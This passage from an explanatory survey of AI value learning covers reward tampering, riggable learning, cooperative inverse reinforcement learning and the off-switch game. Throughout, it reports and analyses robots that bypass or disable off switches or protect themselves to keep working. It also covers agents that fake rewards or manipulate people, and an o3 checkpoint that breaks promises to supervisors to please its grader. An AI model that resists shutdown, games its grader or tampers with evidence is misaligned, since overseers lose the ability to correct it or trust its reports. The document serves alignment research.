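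They also trained agents on a version of this example. An agent on a small grid can walk to some money, worth 10 if banking is right, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is right. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1, and it asks a parent by entering that parent's square. When both parents would say "doctor", an agent trained with a simple learning algorithm learned to ask neither, just as Armstrong's cake agent avoided asking. Its reward function therefore stayed an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards. It went straight for the money, and by that function it earned 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1.

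The comparison agent accepts as right whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, even when it doesn't. It went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. This counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues also explain it with the example of an agent that must follow the instructions someone will put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it learns nothing about them by writing its own.

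The method requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging therefore conflicts with corrigibility, because the more firmly designers fix the learning process, the harder it is to correct a mistake in it later.

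### Tampering with evidence and with people

Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already used Armstrong's principle against the corruption of evidence in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Everitt, Filan and colleagues left that problem to this companion paper. Everitt and Hutter credit Dewey with trying to combine the flexibility of reinforcement learning with an agent whose goals concern the state of the world, but they list his paper among proposals that were "speculative or vague". Their own agent treats its rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function.

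In their chess example, a judge looks at the board and sends 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only what its sensor reports. One set of beliefs, $B$, predicts the sensor's report in each state, and another, $C$, predicts the reward that the true utility function would give. An agent that doesn't know which positions win might give each of the three rewards a probability of 1/3 under $C$. If it has altered the sensor to always report 1, $B$ gives that report a probability of 1. The agent may take an action only if $B$ and $C$ agree in every state it might reach afterwards, which rules out altering the sensor.

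The restriction does all the work. Without it, they prove, the agent values each action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. With it, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\; C(u)\; u(s)$$

where $s$ is a state of the world. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, and designers need not list every form of tampering. But the theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor fails only if the agent deliberately interferes with it, and they leave open how to specify starting beliefs about utility that agree with $B$.

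Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), both at MIRI, gave Dewey more credit. They write in *Embedded Agency* that an advanced reward seeker works against one safeguard after another, but that with Dewey's observation-utility maximiser "the problem vanishes".

That solves only one kind of wireheading. The agent may still manipulate the people it learns from, as Soares had warned. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent could give people a drug that makes them care only about taking it, because that preference is easy to satisfy.

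A learning process based on what people want at the end is riggable in this way. Designers could define the target as what people wanted before the agent acted, as they could put a date on Bostrom's envelope, but the agent would still have to identify the people and work out their wishes. Demski and Garrabrant warn that wireheading could return if object recognition is right only most of the time.

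### Do trained systems seek reward?

Dewey proposed value learning because he expected reinforcement learning to produce agents that seek reward, but he also kept working on rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (2014), he argued that designing rewards to elicit the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult as systems become more general and autonomous. The essay *Reward engineering*, on the website Arbital, credits him with the term "reward engineering" and applies it to methods that replace an objective that is hard to optimise with a proxy defined by another machine learning system.

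Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, challenged the premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, for example getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any. He argues that training with rewards need not produce such an agent, because rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, and those computations may be about pizza rather than reward. In 2023 he specified that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly rather than having it plan ahead with a model of the world.

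Dewey's reward maximiser falls outside that limit, because it picks the action it predicts will bring the most future reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In October 2022, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argued in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that reinforcement learning systems would probably start acting against human interests as they became more powerful.

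Turner later withdrew one of his arguments, that a system would acquire other goals before it learned enough about reward to pursue it. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek it.

Behaviour doesn't easily show whether a model aims to please its grader or to do the task, because both aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents implying that the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse.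 If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write code in different styles. The documents had to cover both parties because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference assumed that others shared it.

They applied this to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The test covered three style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to each of the other parties grew from the earliest stage to the latest. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short Python problems, but weaker and mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

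A further test made the model choose between honesty and finishing the task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

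Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, similar training increased the average shift only from 2 to 15 points.

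The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards than about what its developers want. Dewey's premise was stronger, since he assumed that reward was the agent's final goal. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. It also does not meet Turner's definition, because the model that broke its promise expected to be rewarded for completing the task.

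## How much does Berkeley's work on uncertain rewards owe to Dewey?

In 2016, researchers led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a robot that tries to satisfy a person's goal without knowing what the goal is. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there the same year. The robot resembles Dewey's value learner, but the researchers started from a different body of work and did not cite him.

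The Berkeley researchers started from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell described in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. IRL reverses reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. For instance, if a commuter always walks ten extra minutes to avoid a busy road, an IRL program can infer that she dislikes traffic.

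Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to pick one. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead gave the candidates prior probabilities and updated these on what the person did. Machine learning researchers therefore had a way to infer probabilities over goals from behaviour four years before Dewey's paper. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues modelled an assistant that helps a user whose goal it cannot see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses Ng and Russell, Ramachandran and Amir, and Fern and colleagues as related work.

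### A game with one secret

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later called an assistance game, corrects two faults in plain IRL. A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred might watch its owner in the morning and learn to seek coffee for itself. The CIRL robot aims to maximise the human's reward instead. Plain IRL also assumes that the human acts as if the robot weren't there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

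The game starts with a random draw of the world's initial state and a parameter $\theta$, which determines the reward function. Both players know the distribution $P_0$ from which these are drawn, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and robot's actions. The robot can earn more reward if it learns $\theta$, and the human has a reason to teach it because its mistakes reduce her reward too.

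Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

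Games in which both players have private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is $\theta$. One can therefore replace the two players with a single coordinator, who sees what they both see and gives the human an instruction for each possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent acts without seeing the full state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, not the whole history.

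The proof assumes that the human and robot can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, which the paper calls "clearly infeasible in reality". The experiment simulated both the human and the robot. The human steered the robot around a grid to show it which places were valuable, for 500 different reward functions. The robot learned more when the human chose an instructive route than when she took the most rewarding one.

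### Dewey's agent and the Berkeley robot

| | Dewey's value learner | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What is uncertain | Which utility function over interaction histories is right | The parameter $\theta$, which stays fixed during the game |
| What counts as evidence | Anything in the history that the designer's rule $P_2$ treats as evidence | Mainly the human's actions, given a model of how she chooses them |
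| The human's place | Part of the environment, with no separate role in the formula | A player who knows $\theta$ and can teach the robot |
| Who supplies the prior | The designer, through the pool of utility functions and $P_2$ | The designer, through the possible values of $\theta$ and $P_0$ |

The two designs choose actions in much the same way. If the CIRL robot learns from the human's choice only that $\theta$ is below 1/3, it acts as though $\theta$ were the average, 1/6. Dewey's agent would do the same, because it also weights each goal by its probability. For a human with fixed habits, CIRL in effect supplies the $P_2$ that Dewey left unspecified. A model of the human gives the probability of each action under each goal, and Bayes' rule turns her actions into probabilities for the goals. Dewey's formula doesn't account for a human who changes her behaviour because the robot is learning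 from it.

In the CIRL model, $\theta$ is fixed, so the robot cannot steer its own learning, though a real robot may be able to change what people want.

### When does a robot let people switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has thought of an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

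In an example with invented numbers, the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. A rational human who knows the action's value allows it only if it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits, and it has no reason to disable the switch because the human would use it only to prevent a loss.

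If the robot becomes sure that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, since both options are worth 10. If the human then errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 9, so the robot does better by bypassing her. With its original uncertainty, the robot would still wait for this human, because waiting would be worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. It would stop waiting only if she erred more than 40% of the time.

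Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her decisions closely follow the action's value. The second is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. A car driving a toddler to preschool should know its task well and expect poor decisions from the toddler, so it shouldn't offer an off switch.

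Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The paper contrasts this human with one whom the robot treats as an ordinary part of the environment. If the robot thinks she will decide by tossing a coin, waiting is worth half of 2, so it acts at once. But Dewey's agent can treat the human as part of the environment and still learn from her. If a press of the switch is evidence under $P_2$ that the action was bad, the value learner also values waiting at 6. The robot waits because it treats her decision as evidence about its goal, which Dewey's formula allows.

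### Fully updated deference

A robot that waits only to get information may stop waiting if it can get the information another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human's decision the only source of information about the goal in their game, but they warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the illustration, a robot that could find out whether the action is good without losing anything would gain 6 this way. It would also gain 6 by waiting for a perfect human, but only 5 by waiting for one who errs.

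Yudkowsky and others at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it would rather learn their favourite colour and carry on, because its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask about colour but not to stop making paperclips. If it expects to learn the colour later, it also has a reason to protect itself now.

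Russell replied that such a robot is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its prior gave zero probability to every other kind of goal. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the true goal but included one close enough that pursuing it gave people 99.9% of the value, he added, they would probably still be far better off than without the robot. He saw no problem with a robot that insists on observing if the observation is guaranteed to be harmless. If observing might do harm, he argued, the off-switch argument applies again and the robot has a reason to let people decide.

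Yudkowsky answered that the robot can stop deferring while still uncertain, as long as it expects that further evidence isn't worth gathering. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would end up with a goal far from human values, and the robot would then resist attempts to correct the rule. A rule that led to the right goal would make the robot safe, but that safety wouldn't come from people being able to switch it off.

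Russell's reply is sound for a robot with a suitable prior and a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects their goals. But people need an off switch most when the designers have got the prior or the model wrong, and the off-switch theorem doesn't cover that case.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs games with such mistakes. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. Since $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the robot value it at $2 + 52\theta$, which is 2 or 54, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human can never win more than 2 in a game, so on average she loses whatever she does.

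An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help, because the faulty robot still treats instructions as evidence about $\theta$, and nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would make the safe action look better. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She gets 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also has a problem, since it makes sound robots shut down too. One way of making the robot indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the switch brings even a tiny benefit.

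Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, rather than on the prior and reward function being flawless. He thinks designers could probably describe such a system within CIRL. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats his warning about badly specified uncertainty.

### What connects Russell's group to Dewey?

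Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the CIRL paper, but only on the long-term importance of giving AI the right values. Their technical references cover IRL, optimal teaching and game theory. The off-switch paper cites Soares and colleagues on corrigibility, but neither Bostrom nor Dewey. The documented path from Dewey through Bostrom to CIRL therefore concerns the problem CIRL addresses more than its method.

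Russell and Dewey had already written a paper together, so the missing citations don't show that Russell was unaware of Dewey's work. That paper, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), was first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015. It drew on a conference held that year and formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warn that very capable reinforcement learners may try to manipulate or control their reward signals, and they call for research on systems that can "learn or acquire values at runtime". They suggest IRL as one possible approach, citing Russell's papers of 1998 and 2000.

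This passage is close to Dewey's 2011 argument, with Russell's method as a possible answer. It cites Bostrom on manipulating rewards and Soares on how hard it is to align values, but none of the 85 references is to Dewey's work. The passage shows that Russell had endorsed this case for learning values before CIRL appeared, but not that he took it from Dewey. Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft, so it isn't clear who wrote the passage.

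Dewey later helped to fund Russell's centre, CHAI. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. The organisation's account of the grant names no investigator and does not mention Dewey, but in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) introduced himself as its programme officer for AI risk. The grant account lists inverse reinforcement learning from text and video among the centre's likely topics, so Russell's research direction was already in place.

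Open Philanthropy lists Dewey as the investigator for a later grant of $200,000 to support students and postdoctoral researchers at CHAI. He also investigated a grant of $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with CHAI, and one of $17,000 to publicise Russell's book *Human Compatible*. These grants show that he supported the research, but they don't show that his formula shaped it.

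Researchers outside Berkeley did connect the off-switch game with Dewey. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) cites his 2011 paper for the idea that an agent can learn its utility function, and extends the game to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Two of its five authors, Everitt and Hutter, had already discussed Dewey in their work on wireheading. Carey, by contrast, calls the CIRL robots "value learning systems" without citing Dewey.

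On this evidence, Russell's group most likely developed CIRL from IRL while in contact with people who knew Dewey's argument. The papers show shared concerns and personal contact, but not that the group borrowed his formula.

### Assistance games since 2025

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

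PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that built almost nothing, probably because most of its early moves were wrong and lost points. When the researchers rewarded it only for its own moves, it did slightly better. They warn that this version could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

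AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. A neural network takes the history of the game and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The network's prediction of the plan corresponds to Dewey's $P_2$, but the designers didn't have to write a rule for it by hand, because the network learned to make it from simulated games in which they knew the plan.

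With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant to imitate an expert helper, much as developers train chatbots on examples of good answers. The imitator built 3% of the house and saved the human about four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. The participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it could remove others with the same fault.

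This success depended on a collection of houses that gave the assistant a good prior and let the researchers check its guesses during training. Nobody has a comparable collection of correct human values. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar game for language models, in which the assistant has to work out a user's task through conversation and a second model judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would know the real task. But it might still learn to satisfy the judge instead of the user.

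*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), which takes up the coordination problem that the CIRL paper left open, traces the mathematical study of AI assistance to Fern and Hadfield-Menell, not to Dewey. Earlier algorithms performed well in experiments but had not been proven to find the best joint strategy. For communication games, one class of assistance games, the paper proposes a method in which the human and robot learn separately and one changes its strategy more slowly than the other.

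*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why it matters that the human teaches the robot. Suppose the human makes tea. She may like only tea, or she may like tea and coffee equally and have chosen at random. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing her make tea raises the probability that she likes only tea to 2/3. It can't become certain from this one choice, even if it knows that she acts perfectly rationally. The paper proves that the robot's confidence is limited in this way whenever every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another possible goal. It also studies an alternative in which the human chooses actions that reveal her goal and the robot interprets them knowing that she does so.

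The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists among the field's current concerns situations that people or machines can only partly observe. Suppose a robot has tested a software update and knows that installing it is worth 10, but the human hasn't seen the test and expects the update to fail. She will switch the robot off if it waits, so waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. The robot therefore bypasses her, although she is rational and both want the same thing. If it can show her the test result and she trusts it, waiting is also worth 10.
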